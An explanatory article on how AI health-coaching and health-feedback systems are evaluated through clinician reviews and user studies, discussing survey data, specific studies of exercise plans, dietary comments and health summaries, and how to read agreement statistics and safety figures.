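# Testing AI Health Coaching with Clinical Experts and Potential Users: What the Studies Show about Safety and Usefulness

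## What AI health feedback is and what an evaluation can claim

AI health coaching is advice, feedback or conversation from an AI system, meant to help a person understand or change their health behaviour. It usually deals with sleep, exercise, diet, weight or mood, and newer systems also comment on symptoms, laboratory results and readings from watches and other wearable sensors. Most of these systems run on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and can write answers and hold conversations. Some are built for coaching, while others are general chatbots, such as ChatGPT, that people also ask about health.

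Developers who want to show that an AI health feedback system is good enough tend to run two kinds of study. In an expert review, clinicians, dietitians, coaches or other professionals rate the advice, usually without treating the person who would receive it. In a user study, a small group of potential users try the system before it goes into regular use. Both are quicker and cheaper than a clinical trial, and both provide evidence, though how much depends on the claim being made.

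A hypothetical app reads a week of data from a watch and writes a page of advice. Its user, Ruth, is 58 and takes one tablet a day for high blood pressure. That week she slept an average of five and a half hours a night, woke often, and went for three 20-minute walks. The app praises the walks, recommends a fixed bedtime, and suggests she build up to 30 minutes of brisk walking five days a week, because regular exercise and enough sleep both help keep blood pressure down. Nearly all of this is standard advice, but that doesn't show that the app is safe and useful for Ruth.

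### How many people ask

About a third of American adults now take health questions to AI. The health policy organisation KFF (2026) polled 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 32% had done so in the past year. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June, which found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Since 51% of adults use chatbots at all (Pew Research Center, 2026), about two in three chatbot users bring them health questions. A second KFF (2026) poll, in May, found that 29% of adults use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

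Coaching topics make up a large part of health-related AI use. In *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese report a late-2025 West Health-Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults. Among people who had used AI for health in the previous 30 days, 59% had asked about nutrition or exercise, about as many as had asked about physical symptoms. Most had used general tools, with 61% naming conversational systems such as ChatGPT or Copilot and 55% naming AI built into web search.

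AI is widely used for health, but people disagree about its results. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 37% of adults expect the use of AI in diagnosis and treatment to lead to better health for patients, while 36% expect worse. This use of AI differs from asking a chatbot at home.

### Six claims

Somebody who says that Ruth's app "works" could mean any of the following:

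1. *The advice is accurate.* What the app tells Ruth about sleep, walking and blood pressure is true and fits her data.
2. *Experts find it acceptable.* A clinician or coach who read the page would be content for her to receive it.
3. *Users like it.* Ruth finds it pleasant, relevant and worth opening again.
4. *Users understand it.* She could explain in her own words what to do, why, and when to stop.
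5. *Users act on it well.* She does what would help and avoids what would not.
6. *Their health improves without undue harm.* Her blood pressure comes down, or she is better off in some other way that matters, at an acceptable cost.

Each of these can hold while the next one fails. Every sentence Ruth receives may be true, yet a nurse may object that the app never asks for her blood-pressure readings or tells her when to stop exercising and seek help. Studies have found this gap between accuracy and completeness. In a 2024 study by Zaleski and colleagues, AI exercise recommendations scored 90.7% for accuracy but 41.2% for comprehensiveness, as reported in *Evaluation Strategies for Large Language Model-Based Models in Exercise and Health Coaching* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2025). In 13 health-promotion studies covered by *Is generative artificial intelligence catalyzing a paradigmatic transformation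 in sport science?*, a systematic review, the advice generally followed guidelines but was often generic or incomplete for people with several chronic conditions or complicated health problems.

Suppose the developers fix the omissions by adding warnings, a request for readings and two paragraphs on when to phone the doctor. A panel of clinicians approves the new version, but Ruth stops opening the app because it reads like the leaflet that comes with her tablets. The developers then make the tone more cheerful and add a weekly "recovery score". Ruth enjoys this. When she scores 82, she concludes that her blood pressure is under control, even though the app has never measured it.

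Survey answers suggest that people can be satisfied with AI health information without being able to judge whether it is true. In KFF's first poll, 92% of people who had asked AI about their physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the quality of the answers, though only 19% were very satisfied. In KFF's second poll, 44% of all adults, and about three in ten of those who use AI for health every month, were not confident that they could tell whether health information from a chatbot was true or false.

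Understanding advice does not guarantee sensible action either. Ruth may fully understand the advice but not act on it because her shift starts at six and the evenings are dark. Or she may walk for a month, feel well, and halve her tablet, which the app neither suggested nor warned her against. She may also follow every recommendation for three months without any change in her blood pressure. Her broken nights could be caused by sleep apnoea, which a fixed bedtime does not treat. In this disorder, breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, which tends to raise blood pressure.

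The six claims do not form a strict sequence. Ruth could benefit from advice she dislikes, and walking can lower blood pressure even if the explanation of why it does so is wrong. Evidence for one claim does not by itself support another. An evaluation has to measure the other claim too, or give a good reason to expect that it follows.

### Safety and usefulness

Safety depends on how severe the harm from advice is and how likely it is to happen. An evaluation has to assess severity and likelihood separately, because an average safety rating of 4.6 out of 5 could completely hide a rare but grave harm, such as a stroke after Ruth halves her tablet. Sore calves after the first week of brisk walking would be common but trivial.

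AI health feedback can cause harm through omissions as well as false statements, and omissions are harder to notice because nothing on the page is wrong. In the *Newsweek* article *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*, Tanatarova (2026) quotes the physician Naheed Ali on a person who is always tired and asks which supplements would help. The AI will probably list iron, B12 and vitamin D without suggesting that thyroid trouble, anaemia, sleep apnoea or depression might need a proper assessment. Ruth's app makes the same mistake when it responds to her broken nights by recommending a bedtime.

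AI health advice can also cause harm by delaying care. Among the recent users whom Raynes and Maese describe, 14% said that AI information or advice had led them to skip a visit to a healthcare provider in the past 30 days. Some of those visits were probably unnecessary, but a survey cannot show which. Tanatarova also mentions a Florida man's lawsuit against OpenAI, which alleges that ChatGPT's advice discouraged him from getting treatment and that he nearly died after a pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. The allegation is unproven, and one case cannot show how often such harm occurs, but it illustrates what a severe case would look like.

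Advice can also alarm people needlessly. The dentist Andrew Elnazir told Tanatarova about patients who arrive already worried about extensive dental work because of what a chatbot said about a photo of their teeth. Ruth might similarly get an alert about one odd heart-rate reading, lose a night's sleep and go to the emergency department. A developer who adds a warning for every remote possibility will miss fewer problems but frighten more people, so a safety evaluation has to count both omissions and needless alarms.

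Users' judgments are a weak guide to whether AI health advice is safe. In the West Health-Gallup survey, 11% of recent users said that AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe. This figure leaves out dangerous advice that sounded reasonable, and it may include safe advice that seemed strange.

AI health advice can improve overall without becoming safer, so reporting only the improvement can mislead. *Prompt design in large language model health coaching chatbots* (Incze, Khademioore and colleagues, 2026) reviews 12 studies of how prompts, the written instructions given to a model, affect its coaching. In one of these studies, by Reis and colleagues (2024), LLMs wrote medication instructions for 104 outpatient scenarios. Compared with a basic prompt, a more elaborate one that also told the model to avoid bias raised the share of fully adequate instructions from 6.7% to 17.3%, but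 it also raised the share that could lead a patient to take the medicine incorrectly from 24.0% to 31.7%.

Advice is useful only if a person understands it, acts on it, and ends up better off than they would have with the alternative. Most of the difficulty is in the last condition.

### Compared with what, measured how, and in whom

Ruth's blood pressure might fall in the two months after she installs the app, but it might have fallen anyway. Spring may have arrived, her doctor may have changed her dose, or she may have installed the app after an unusually bad week and then returned to normal. To tell whether the app made a difference, a study needs a comparison group of people as similar as possible to the app's users who instead receive, for example, no help, a leaflet, the same app without the LLM, or a human coach.

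The importance of this shows in a 2026 trial by Jörke and colleagues, one of 13 studies that Silacci, Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for promoting physical activity*, reviewed. One group used a coaching app with an LLM and the other used an app without one. Measured activity rose in both groups, with no clear advantage for the LLM. Had there been only the LLM group, the whole rise would have looked like the coach's achievement. (The trial was too small to exclude a modest difference. The people with the LLM coach also used the app far more and reported more positive attitudes to exercise.)

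The right alternative to compare an app with depends on the user. In KFF's first poll, 19% of people who had used AI for health named the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, rising to 32% among those with household incomes below $40,000. For these people, the realistic alternative may be a web search. Ruth has a doctor and could ask the practice nurse. The same app might be more useful than a web search but less useful than the nurse, so a claim that it is "useful" is incomplete unless it names the alternative.

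A second problem is that the outcomes people care about are slow to appear. Ruth wants to avoid a stroke or a heart attack, and a study that counted those would need thousands of participants and several years. Researchers therefore rely on a proxy outcome, which they measure in place of the one that matters. They can measure blood pressure instead of strokes, minutes of walking instead of blood pressure, or Ruth's intention to walk instead of her walking. They can also ask an expert to guess whether she would stick to the plan, instead of measuring her intention. Each substitution saves time but assumes that the proxy predicts the outcome it replaces. Decades of drug trials support the link between blood pressure and strokes, but there is much less evidence for the other links.

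In some trials, proxy measures have not matched behaviour. In a six-month experiment, Silacci and colleagues gave some participants a human exercise partner and others an AI one. People formed a stronger working alliance, the sense of pursuing a goal together, with the AI partners. Yet those with human partners took more steps than those with one version of the AI partner, and activity showed no overall increase over the control group. More than half of the participants dropped out, so the result on steps is uncertain. Behaviour can also change when a proxy does not. In a 2024 trial with 66 adults, Sun and colleagues found that a humorous chatbot increased step counts without changing motivation, so a study that measured only motivation would have missed the effect. Analyses of what people type measure conversation, so they are even less direct evidence about health. *Artificial Intelligence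 as a Personal Coach*, a narrative review, describes an analysis of 4,352 messages between 38 students and an LLM well-being coach, which found signs of agency or autonomy in the conversations of 97.4% of participants.

It also matters who judges the feedback. An expert can notice, as Ruth cannot, that it fails to ask about blood-pressure readings, but doesn't know about her early shifts. A potential user can tell researchers whether the page makes sense and appeals to people like her. She often gives her opinion in a single session, sometimes while looking at a persona (a written or data-based profile of another person, real or invented), and her answer has few consequences for her. An actual user reads advice about her own body, perhaps while worried, and decides what to do next.

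Potential users in a study may also differ from the people who most need the advice. High blood pressure, for example, mainly affects older people, but the studies that Silacci and colleagues reviewed mostly recruited healthy, digitally engaged adults and included few older people or people with complex chronic conditions. Kikuchi and colleagues found that younger adults are also more likely to use chatbots for health, with 44% of those under 30 doing so, compared with 17% of those aged 65 and over.

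### What the existing studies measure

Lai and colleagues mapped the methods researchers use to evaluate LLMs for exercise or health coaching, and found 20 studies published between March 2023 and July 2025. Sixteen used human ratings, typically expert scores and user surveys. Eight used automated measures, such as whether a model correctly classified a movement or counted repetitions. The human ratings can show that experts accept the advice or that users like it, and the automated measures cover a narrow part of accuracy. Only eight studies took place in a real or simulated user setting. None followed people long enough to see lasting changes in behaviour or physical condition.

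The reviewers also scored each study's rigour out of five, with one point each for a user setting, data from real users, a validated questionnaire, a report of how well the raters agreed, and a comparison with some baseline. They report a median of 2.5. That exact figure deserves little weight, because the text and the scoring table differ by about one study on several counts and nobody has validated the score. In both the text and the table, fewer than half the studies reported agreement between raters, which is a serious gap because the field depends on ratings.

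A study can earn a perfect score without showing that anyone's health improved. One of the two studies that earned five points was a 2025 test of GPTCoach by Jörke and colleagues, in which 16 people brought three months of their own health data to an LLM coach. Independent coders judged about 93% of its behaviour compatible with motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out a person's own reasons for change, and participants rated its personalisation at 4.6 out of 5. These results are careful evidence that the system converses like a trained coach and that people like it, but they don't show whether participants exercised more afterwards. Lai and colleagues also excluded commercial systems such as WHOOP Coach because the makers publish too little technical detail, so the review provides the least evidence about the products that people buy.

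More recent reviews have similar findings. Of the 13 studies of activity coaches that Silacci and colleagues collected up to April 2026, three measured physical activity objectively and two followed people over a sustained period. Of the 12 studies that Incze and colleagues collected, ten assessed the quality of the output, six the user's experience and four some aspect of safety, such as medication errors or gaps in exercise guidance. None measured harm to patients directly. Only one looked at clinical outcomes, a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues that included a trial with 202 participants. Depression, anxiety and loneliness fell in the groups that used specially designed counselling chatbots but did not change significantly in the group that used the unmodified model. A week later, only the improvement in anxiety remained.

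## Reviews of AI advice by clinicians and coaches

An expert review turns professional opinions of AI advice into numbers. The makers of Ruth's app could show her page of advice to five nurses and ask each whether it is accurate and safe, and whether it leaves out anything important. If they did the same with pages for 50 users, they could report that the nurses found the advice safe in, say, 97% of ratings. That figure would depend on the advice and the nurses, but also on which users the makers picked, what they compared the advice with and how they worded the questions.

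Lee, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2026), a team from Google and the University of California, Los Angeles, asked coaches and clinicians to rate 12-week exercise and sleep plans that an LLM had written from people's watch data. In *The anatomy of a personal health agent*, Heydari, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave physicians health summaries from another Google system. In *Using Large Language Models to Generate Dietary Feedback Similar to Human Experts*, Dai, Cui and colleagues (2026) had dietitians in China rate comments on people's meals, some written by LLMs and some by human experts.

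### Choosing the cases

All three teams based their reviews on real people's records, which tend to contain awkward combinations that invented cases would lack. Dai and colleagues chose 20 meals from a weight-management app to cover different kinds of people, degrees of overweight and times of day. Heydari and colleagues used data from WEAR-ME, a Google study whose participants wore a Fitbit or Pixel Watch, gave blood samples and answered questionnaires. Clinicians helped the team identify the ten most common health profiles among 1,165 participants, and the physicians reviewed summaries for 30 people, three from each profile.

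Lee and colleagues used a larger WEAR-ME group of 2,780 people and defined five personas by steps, sleep, weight and an estimate of "health age". The "Recovery Bottleneck" persona covers people who take at least 10,000 steps a day but sleep less than seven hours. The "Multi-Risk Challenger" persona covers overweight people who take fewer than 5,000 steps a day, sleep less than seven hours and have a health age at least a year above their actual age. The team drew ten people at random from each persona, then dropped one case because a software fault had put the same plan in both columns, which left 49.

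Drawing equal numbers of cases from each persona guarantees that the review includes unusual people, but the average result then does not describe the average user. People with the healthiest persona made up 2.8% of the participants and a fifth of the cases. The five personas cover 1,079 people, or 39% of the participants, so most participants fit none of them. Ruth wouldn't fit any of them either if her walks brought her to 6,000 steps a day, because no persona combines moderate activity with short sleep.

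The cases also had cleaner data than many users would have, because Heydari and colleagues excluded people who had worn the watch too briefly or unreliably, or who had too many missing readings. In everyday use, someone might not wear the watch for four days, and the app would still write them a page of advice.

Once the cases are chosen, the AI system writes its advice. In all three reviews, the experts read one finished text per case, so they could not see how the system would respond if the person asked a follow-up question or objected to the plan.

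### Choosing a comparison

A score of 4.2 out of 5 is hard to interpret on its own because some experts rate generously and some cases are easy. Researchers therefore usually have the experts also rate a second text about the same case, written by another AI system or by a human professional. Depending on which they choose, the review can show how the AI's advice compares with another system's or with a professional's.

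Lee and colleagues wanted to know whether forecasts improve an AI coach. Their system first calculates a health age from a person's resting heart rate, daily steps, sleep and minutes of vigorous activity. The formula uses published links between these readings and disease. It counts a risk about 10% higher as one extra year and makes some adjustment for overlap between the readings. Ruth's five and a half hours of sleep would add about 0.8 years.

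A second model, which the team trained on records from about 97,000 Fitbit users, then forecasts how the person's readings would develop over 12 weeks under different habits. The system ranks the possible changes in habit with this score:

score = (health age if nothing changes − health age with the change) ÷ (1 + effort)

The system calculates effort by dividing each change in steps, sleep or exercise by how much that habit normally varies for the person, then squaring the results and adding them up. It then divides the forecast gain by one plus the effort to get a score. Suppose Ruth's daily steps usually vary by about 1,000. Adding 2,000 steps a day would count as an effort of 4, so a forecast gain of 1.5 years would score 1.5 ÷ 5 = 0.3. Adding only 1,000 steps would count as an effort of 1, so a gain of 0.8 years would score 0.8 ÷ 2 = 0.4, and the system would rank the easier change higher.

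Finally, an LLM writes a plan from up to three of the best options and a forecast of what happens if the person carries on as before. For the comparison, the same LLM wrote a plan from the same watch history without the health age or the forecasts. This is a well-designed test of what the forecasts add, but it does not show whether either plan is as good as one from a human coach.

It also doesn't show that the forecasts are right. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the forecasting model learned from people who happened to change their habits. Someone who starts walking more may also be eating better or recovering from an illness, and the model could attribute all of the improvement to walking.

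Dai and colleagues did include a human comparison, in which two nutrition experts wrote comments on the 20 meals and a third checked them. Five LLMs commented on the same meals: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, a small open model called ChatGLM3-6B, and two versions of ChatGLM3-6B with extra training. One version was trained on 7,305 comments that working dietitians had sent to users of the app. The other was trained on longer versions of those comments, written by GPT-3.5.

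"Human expert" can mean quite different things. The working dietitians' comments averaged about 40 Chinese characters, while the rewritten ones averaged about 125. The people who rewrote them knew they were writing for a test and had a colleague to check their work. An LLM that falls short of the rewritten comments might still give users more than they currently get from a busy dietitian. If it beats only the 40-character comments, it is not necessarily better than a dietitian with more time.

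### Hiding the source

Experts may judge a text more harshly or more kindly if they know an AI system wrote it, so researchers remove the labels and shuffle the order, which they call blinding. Dai and colleagues randomised the order of the six comments on each meal, and Lee and colleagues randomly chose which of two plans the experts saw as "Plan 1".

Even without labels, reviewers have other clues to who wrote a comment, most obviously its length. The three general-purpose models in the dietary study wrote longer comments than the human experts, and Dai and colleagues note that this may have raised the models' scores for completeness. A dietitian who reads six comments on each of 20 meals will probably also start to recognise the styles.

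Lee and colleagues controlled more carefully for writing style. In early tests, the LLM tended to write warm, flowing advice when it was given the forecasts and dry, bulleted summaries when it wasn't, so experts might have preferred the plans with forecasts only for their warmer writing. The team rewrote the instructions so that both kinds of plan had 500 to 700 words, the same four-part layout and the same supportive tone.

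The blinding could not hide the forecasts, because only one plan in each pair included the reader's health age and descriptions of alternative futures. After a few pairs, a coach could have sorted the plans into two kinds without knowing which kind the researchers hoped would win. The blinding prevented coaches from favouring a system they knew, but a general liking for forecasts could still have affected the result.

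### Asking the experts

In all three reviews, every expert on a panel rated every case. This takes a lot of expert time, but it keeps a strict rater from getting all the difficult cases by chance, and it lets researchers measure inter-rater agreement, or how closely different raters score the same answer. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the Google study, reports that the physicians spent 77 hours on 300 ratings, or about 15 minutes each. Each of the four dietitians in China gave 480 scores.

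Reviewers also need to know enough to answer the questions they are asked. Lee and colleagues had five certified health or exercise coaches judge motivation and habits, and five physicians judge safety and physiology. Heydari and colleagues used physicians for the summaries but recruited 17 ordinary users to test whether answers took account of conditions such as diabetes or kidney disease. Users can say whether an answer seems personal and trustworthy, but most could not say whether a vigorous exercise plan is dangerous for someone with a particular heart condition.

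Experts score each text with a rubric, a written set of questions and criteria. Depending on the rubric, they answer yes or no, choose the better of two texts, or use a Likert scale, a graded scale that often runs from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The name of a criterion can suggest more than it covers. In the dietary study, "usefulness" meant that the dietitian could use the comment as a template for their own feedback, so a comment could score high without helping the person who ate the meal. "Professionalism" combined nutritional accuracy, tailoring and a sound response in one score, so a low score could mean that the comment was wrong or just that it was generic.

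The dietitians rated four of the five LLMs as significantly more empathetic than the human experts, and never disagreed that an LLM's comment showed empathy. The three general-purpose models also scored higher than the experts for completeness, but the model trained on the working dietitians' short messages scored lower, presumably because it had learned to be brief. The model trained on the rewritten data came closest to the human experts overall, with no significant difference in professionalism (p = 0.510) or usefulness (p = 0.498).

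The study's finding of no significant difference does not show that the sources are equally good, because a review with four dietitians and 20 meals, or 80 ratings per source, can miss a real difference. To show that two sources are about equally good, researchers must decide in advance how large a difference would matter and collect enough ratings to rule it out. The study also used comments in Chinese and models that are now old, so it is a poor guide to current systems or to other languages, in which an LLM may make different mistakes.

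When researchers add up ratings, readers need to check what the total counts. In the review of coaching plans, five experts on each panel judged the same 49 cases, which gives 245 ratings per panel. Because the five opinions of each plan overlap, they carry less information than opinions of five different plans would.

### What coaches and clinicians thought of the forecasts

The coaches preferred the plans with forecasts, choosing them as better overall in 175 of 245 comparisons (71.4%) and as the plans people were more likely to stick to in 174 (71.0%). All five coaches favored these plans, and a majority of coaches preferred them in 43 of the 49 cases, so the result doesn't depend on one coach or a few unusual cases. Because the coaches had to choose one plan in each comparison, the percentages measure how often they preferred the plans with forecasts, not how much better they thought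 those plans were.

Lee and colleagues generated the plans from data that people had already recorded, and the experts judged them without anyone having followed them. "Adherence" here is therefore a proxy outcome, a coach's prediction about a stranger. The 71.0% means that coaches usually expected people to keep to one plan better than the other, not that 71% of people would keep to it. People might abandon both. The totals for quality and adherence are almost identical, perhaps because people do follow good plans, but the coaches may also have formed one overall impression and used it to answer both questions.

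The detailed ratings show more clearly what the experts liked. The table gives the percentage of their plan ratings that were "yes" or, where marked, the highest of three grades.

| What the experts judged | With forecasts | Without forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| **Coaches** | | |
| Contrasts the benefits of change with carrying on as before | 73.5% | 5.7% |
| Gives a compelling reason to change, without fear or shame | 75.5% | 28.6% |
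| Conveys control over the future | 97.1% | 59.4% |
| Behaviour-change strategies (highest grade) | 50.2% | 20.4% |
| Realistic and not overwhelming | 98.8% | 82.9% |
| Supportive tone | 98.4% | 83.3% |
| Easy to understand | 84.9% | 89.8% |
| Combines different readings (highest grade) | 49.0% | 48.6% |
| **Clinicians** | | |
| Exercise within safe intensity limits | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| Physiological claims correct | 97.1% | 97.6% |
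| Biologically plausible within 12 weeks | 86.1% | 81.6% |
| Tailored to the person's starting point (highest grade) | 72.2% | 52.2% |

The largest difference is the least surprising, because only one of the two plans had a forecast of what would happen if the person changed nothing, and so only that plan could easily contrast the two outcomes. This row is mostly evidence that the LLM used the information it received.

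The rows on tone and behaviour-change strategies are harder to explain, because the LLM had the same instructions on both for every plan. Having a concrete forecast may have helped it write better advice throughout, or coaches who were impressed by the forecast may have rated the whole plan more highly. The ratings fit both explanations. A third set of plans with plausible but made-up forecasts would help to separate them. If coaches liked those plans just as much, the accuracy of the forecasts would have mattered little to the result.

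Clinicians rated the two kinds of plan about equally safe. They judged the exercise to be within safe limits in 243 of 245 ratings of the plans with forecasts and in 239 of 245 ratings of the plans without them, a difference that chance could easily produce (P = 0.289). This is reassuring about exercise intensity, but it doesn't cover other ways a plan can do harm, such as leading somebody to put off seeing a doctor.

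The clinicians were less satisfied with the plans' forecasts. In about one in seven ratings, they did not find the plan with forecasts biologically plausible within 12 weeks. Some plans for the "Multi-Risk Challenger" persona forecast that the person's health age would fall by four or five years in that time, which clinicians considered too optimistic. The health age formula may be partly responsible because it includes daily steps, so walking more lowers the result immediately, before the body has changed. People in this persona averaged 3,341 steps a day, and increasing that to 8,000 would lower their calculated health age by about 2.8 years even if nothing else changed.

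The coaches' preference for the plans with forecasts was strongest for this same persona, at 40 of 50 comparisons. The promises that clinicians doubted may have helped make the plans look motivating. A developer who had asked only coaches would have seen the study's best result for the persona whose plans were most likely to overpromise.

The review also revealed a mistake that the developers can fix. For the "Recovery Bottleneck" persona, some plans recommended even more walking for people who already walked more than 10,000 steps a day and needed sleep instead. The coaches' preference for the forecasts fell to 60% in this group. Lee and colleagues traced the problem to their software, which capped sleep targets at nine hours but had no cap for steps.

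To cover more people, the team also used an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers by a rubric. It compared 2,613 pairs of plans and favoured the same kind of plan as the coaches did. This result adds less evidence than so many comparisons normally would, because the main judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, had also written the plans. The team also instructed it to accept clearly worded forecasts as legitimate, so its scores could not reflect the clinicians' objections to them.

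### Safety gaps in 17% of summaries

The review of coaching plans addressed a narrow question about safety, while Heydari and colleagues asked physicians about potential harm in general. Diaz (2026) covered their answers in the Becker's Hospital Review article *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps*, reporting that the system showed "safety gaps in 17% of summaries".

The system is one part of Google's Personal Health Agent, a research prototype that divides its work among several specialised LLM agents. This part interprets health information and can consult medical sources. It received questionnaire answers, watch readings and laboratory results for each of the 30 people, and wrote an overview of each person's health without being asked a particular question. Gemini, the LLM on which the agent is built, wrote summaries from the same data. Five physicians compared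 the overviews with the summaries without knowing which system had written which.

The physicians found no or minimal potential harm in 83% of cases, mild potential harm in 15%, and moderate to severe potential harm in 2%. The 17% combines the last two figures, so most of that potential harm is mild. Nobody had relied on the summaries, so the physicians were judging what might happen if somebody did.

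The figure is also very probably a percentage of ratings, not summaries, because the agent wrote only 30 summaries and 2% of 30 is less than one. If five physicians each rated 30 summaries, there would be 150 ratings, and 2% of 150 is three. In that case, 17% would be about 25 ratings.

Those 25 ratings could all concern the same five summaries, each of which worried every physician. The agent would then have made a few serious or obvious mistakes, and the developers would know where to look. Or the ratings could concern 25 different summaries, each of which worried one physician, which would mean that almost every summary contained something that some physician disliked. The three ratings of moderate to severe harm might likewise concern one summary or three. Developers can't tell how the ratings were distributed from "17% of summaries" and would need the ratings for each summary.

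The same physicians liked the agent's summaries much better than Gemini's. They judged them comprehensive in 96.4% of ratings, against 64.2% for Gemini, and rated 65% of them useful or very useful, against 30%. In direct comparisons, they found the agent's summary more trustworthy 82.4% of the time. These ratings don't offset the 17% harm figure, because a more complete summary can still contain a sentence that could be harmful, and it has more sentences where this can happen. The main text of the article gives no harm figures for Gemini, so these results don't show whether the agent was safer.

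The 17% figure comes from one task, 30 people and models from the Gemini 2 family, which are older than the one that wrote the coaching plans, so it isn't a general rate for AI health advice. It does show that physicians can find a meaningful amount of potential harm in advice they otherwise rate highly. Heydari and colleagues call the harm ratings "non-trivial" and recommend that clinicians review high-risk failures in future versions. They also want tests of whether the AI falsely reassures people or sends them to a doctor unnecessarily.

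### What experts are good at finding

Expert review works best for problems that are visible in the written advice but take training to recognise. Experts can spot a false statement about physiology, a 12-week forecast that is physically impossible, or a contraindication (a reason that otherwise good advice is wrong for a particular person).

Clinicians and coaches can also notice omissions, as the physicians did when they withheld a "comprehensive" rating from more than a third of Gemini's summaries. Written comments can be more useful than scores for finding these gaps. Lee and colleagues required coaches to explain each choice of plan, and a developer can learn what to change from such explanations but not from a figure like 71.4%.

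Experts can only find a contraindication if they know about the condition or medicine behind it. Lee and colleagues list age, body measurements and watch data as inputs to their plans, but no diagnoses or medicines. Their system would therefore have planned for Ruth without information about her blood-pressure tablet. If that tablet were a beta blocker, it would slow her heart, and the system could mistake her low heart rate for a sign of fitness. A clinician who saw only the same watch data would have no reason to object. Reviewers should get the person's full medical record, even if the AI system didn't, because otherwise they can miss the same problems.

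### What experts cannot see

Expert reviewers can assess the advice, but they don't see how users respond to it. When the coaches judged that a plan was easy to understand, they were guessing how it would read to someone without their training. They already know what a resting heart rate is and why it matters. A user might take "build up to 30 minutes" to mean 30 minutes tomorrow, and no coach would see the mistake. A user might also stop after an encouraging first paragraph and miss the warning at the end, while an expert with 15 minutes for each text reads all of it carefully.

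People also leave out information when they use an AI system. The dietitians in China judged each comment against the meal that the user had recorded. If the user had forgotten to enter a bag of crisps, an excellent comment on the recorded meal would have earned full marks despite missing the crisps. The gaps can be larger in a conversation. Ruth might ask why she is tired without mentioning that she takes a tablet or wakes up several times a night. An expert who rates the answer to a complete case doesn't find out how the AI would answer the question Ruth would really have typed.

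The main limitation of these reviews is that experts cannot see what people do. The coaches who reviewed the plans rightly pointed out that a watch cannot detect work schedules, caring for relatives or whether there is anywhere to walk. But they could not tell which of these obstacles would stop a particular person and which that person would find a way around. Each plan had three four-week phases, meant to lay a foundation, build on it and sustain the new habits. A reviewer reads the third phase as if the first two had gone to plan, but a user might get the flu in week three, skip the second phase and start again at the level meant for week nine.

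## How reliable expert ratings are

Experts often disagree even about what a text says. If one nurse calls Ruth's advice safe and another calls it dangerous, one of them may have missed something, or they may mean different things by "safe". Averaging their scores hides the disagreement. Researchers can check for it by measuring inter-rater agreement, but the usual measures can give very different results for the same ratings.

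### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of answers that two raters rated the same. It is easy to understand, but it is misleadingly high whenever almost every answer gets the same rating.

Suppose two clinicians each rate 100 answers from Ruth's app as safe or unsafe. Both call the same 94 safe, and each flags a different three of the remaining six as unsafe.

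| | Clinician B: safe | Clinician B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clinician A: safe** | 94 | 3 | 97 |
| **Clinician A: unsafe** | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | 97 | 3 | 100 |

The two clinicians agree on 94% of the answers, but they never flag the same answer as dangerous. If the developers fixed only the answers that both clinicians had flagged, they would leave every flagged answer unchanged.

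Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often the raters would agree if each assigned "safe" and "unsafe" at random in their usual proportions. Both clinicians call 97% of answers safe, so by chance they would both say "safe" for 0.97 × 0.97 = 94.09% of answers and both say "unsafe" for 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.09%, a total of 94.18%. Their observed agreement is 94%, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.9418) ÷ (1 − 0.9418), or about −0.03. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1 and chance agreement gives 0, so these two clinicians did slightly worse than chance. If each had called half the answers unsafe and they had still disagreed on six, their agreement would also be 94%, but kappa would be 0.88.

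Kappa is unstable when flags are rare. If the two clinicians had agreed on just one of the three answers each flagged, kappa would have risen from −0.03 to 0.31. Some researchers therefore add Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and stays high when one rating dominates. AC1 is 0.94 for the original 100 answers. This fairly describes how the clinicians rated most answers, but a safety review is mainly concerned with the six that either clinician flagged. The table shows their disagreement on those six more clearly than any of these statistics.

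Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Alpha works with any number of raters, even if some of them skipped some answers. On a five-point scale, it can also treat ratings of 1 and 5 as a bigger disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5. For the two clinicians, alpha is about −0.03, similar to kappa.

Researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC) to measure the reliability of numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters or noise. Papers may report it for a single rater or for the average of a panel. The panel figure is higher because individual raters' quirks partly cancel out. If the ICC for a single rater is 0.2, the ICC for the average of three such raters is 0.43, so readers need to check which figure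 a paper gives.

### When every score is the same

The ICC also depends on how much the answers differ, which makes it hard to interpret in one study of advice for women who had recently given birth. *Beyond accuracy* (Zhao, Zhang and Liu, 2026) compared ChatGPT 5.5 with DeepSeek V3 at a hospital in Xi'an, China. In one part of the study, 120 women each asked three related questions. Three experienced clinical experts scored each model's three answers together, from 1 to 5, and each woman scored the answers to her own questions.

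All 120 sets of DeepSeek's answers scored 3 for completeness (standard deviation 0.00), and the experts also gave every set a 3 for helpfulness. All 120 women rated DeepSeek exactly 3 for both satisfaction and usefulness. In another part of the study, ChatGPT wrote 120 nursing care plans, and every one scored 5 for safety.

The answers may really have been that uniform, or the scale may have been too coarse to pick up the differences. Raters might also have come to recognise each model's style and given it a standard score instead of judging each answer. The experts' individual scores may also have varied more than the final scores show, because each final score is the median of three. Scores of 1, 3 and 5 have the same median as scores of 3, 3 and 3, so the standard deviation can be zero even when the experts disagreed and one of them gave a very low score.

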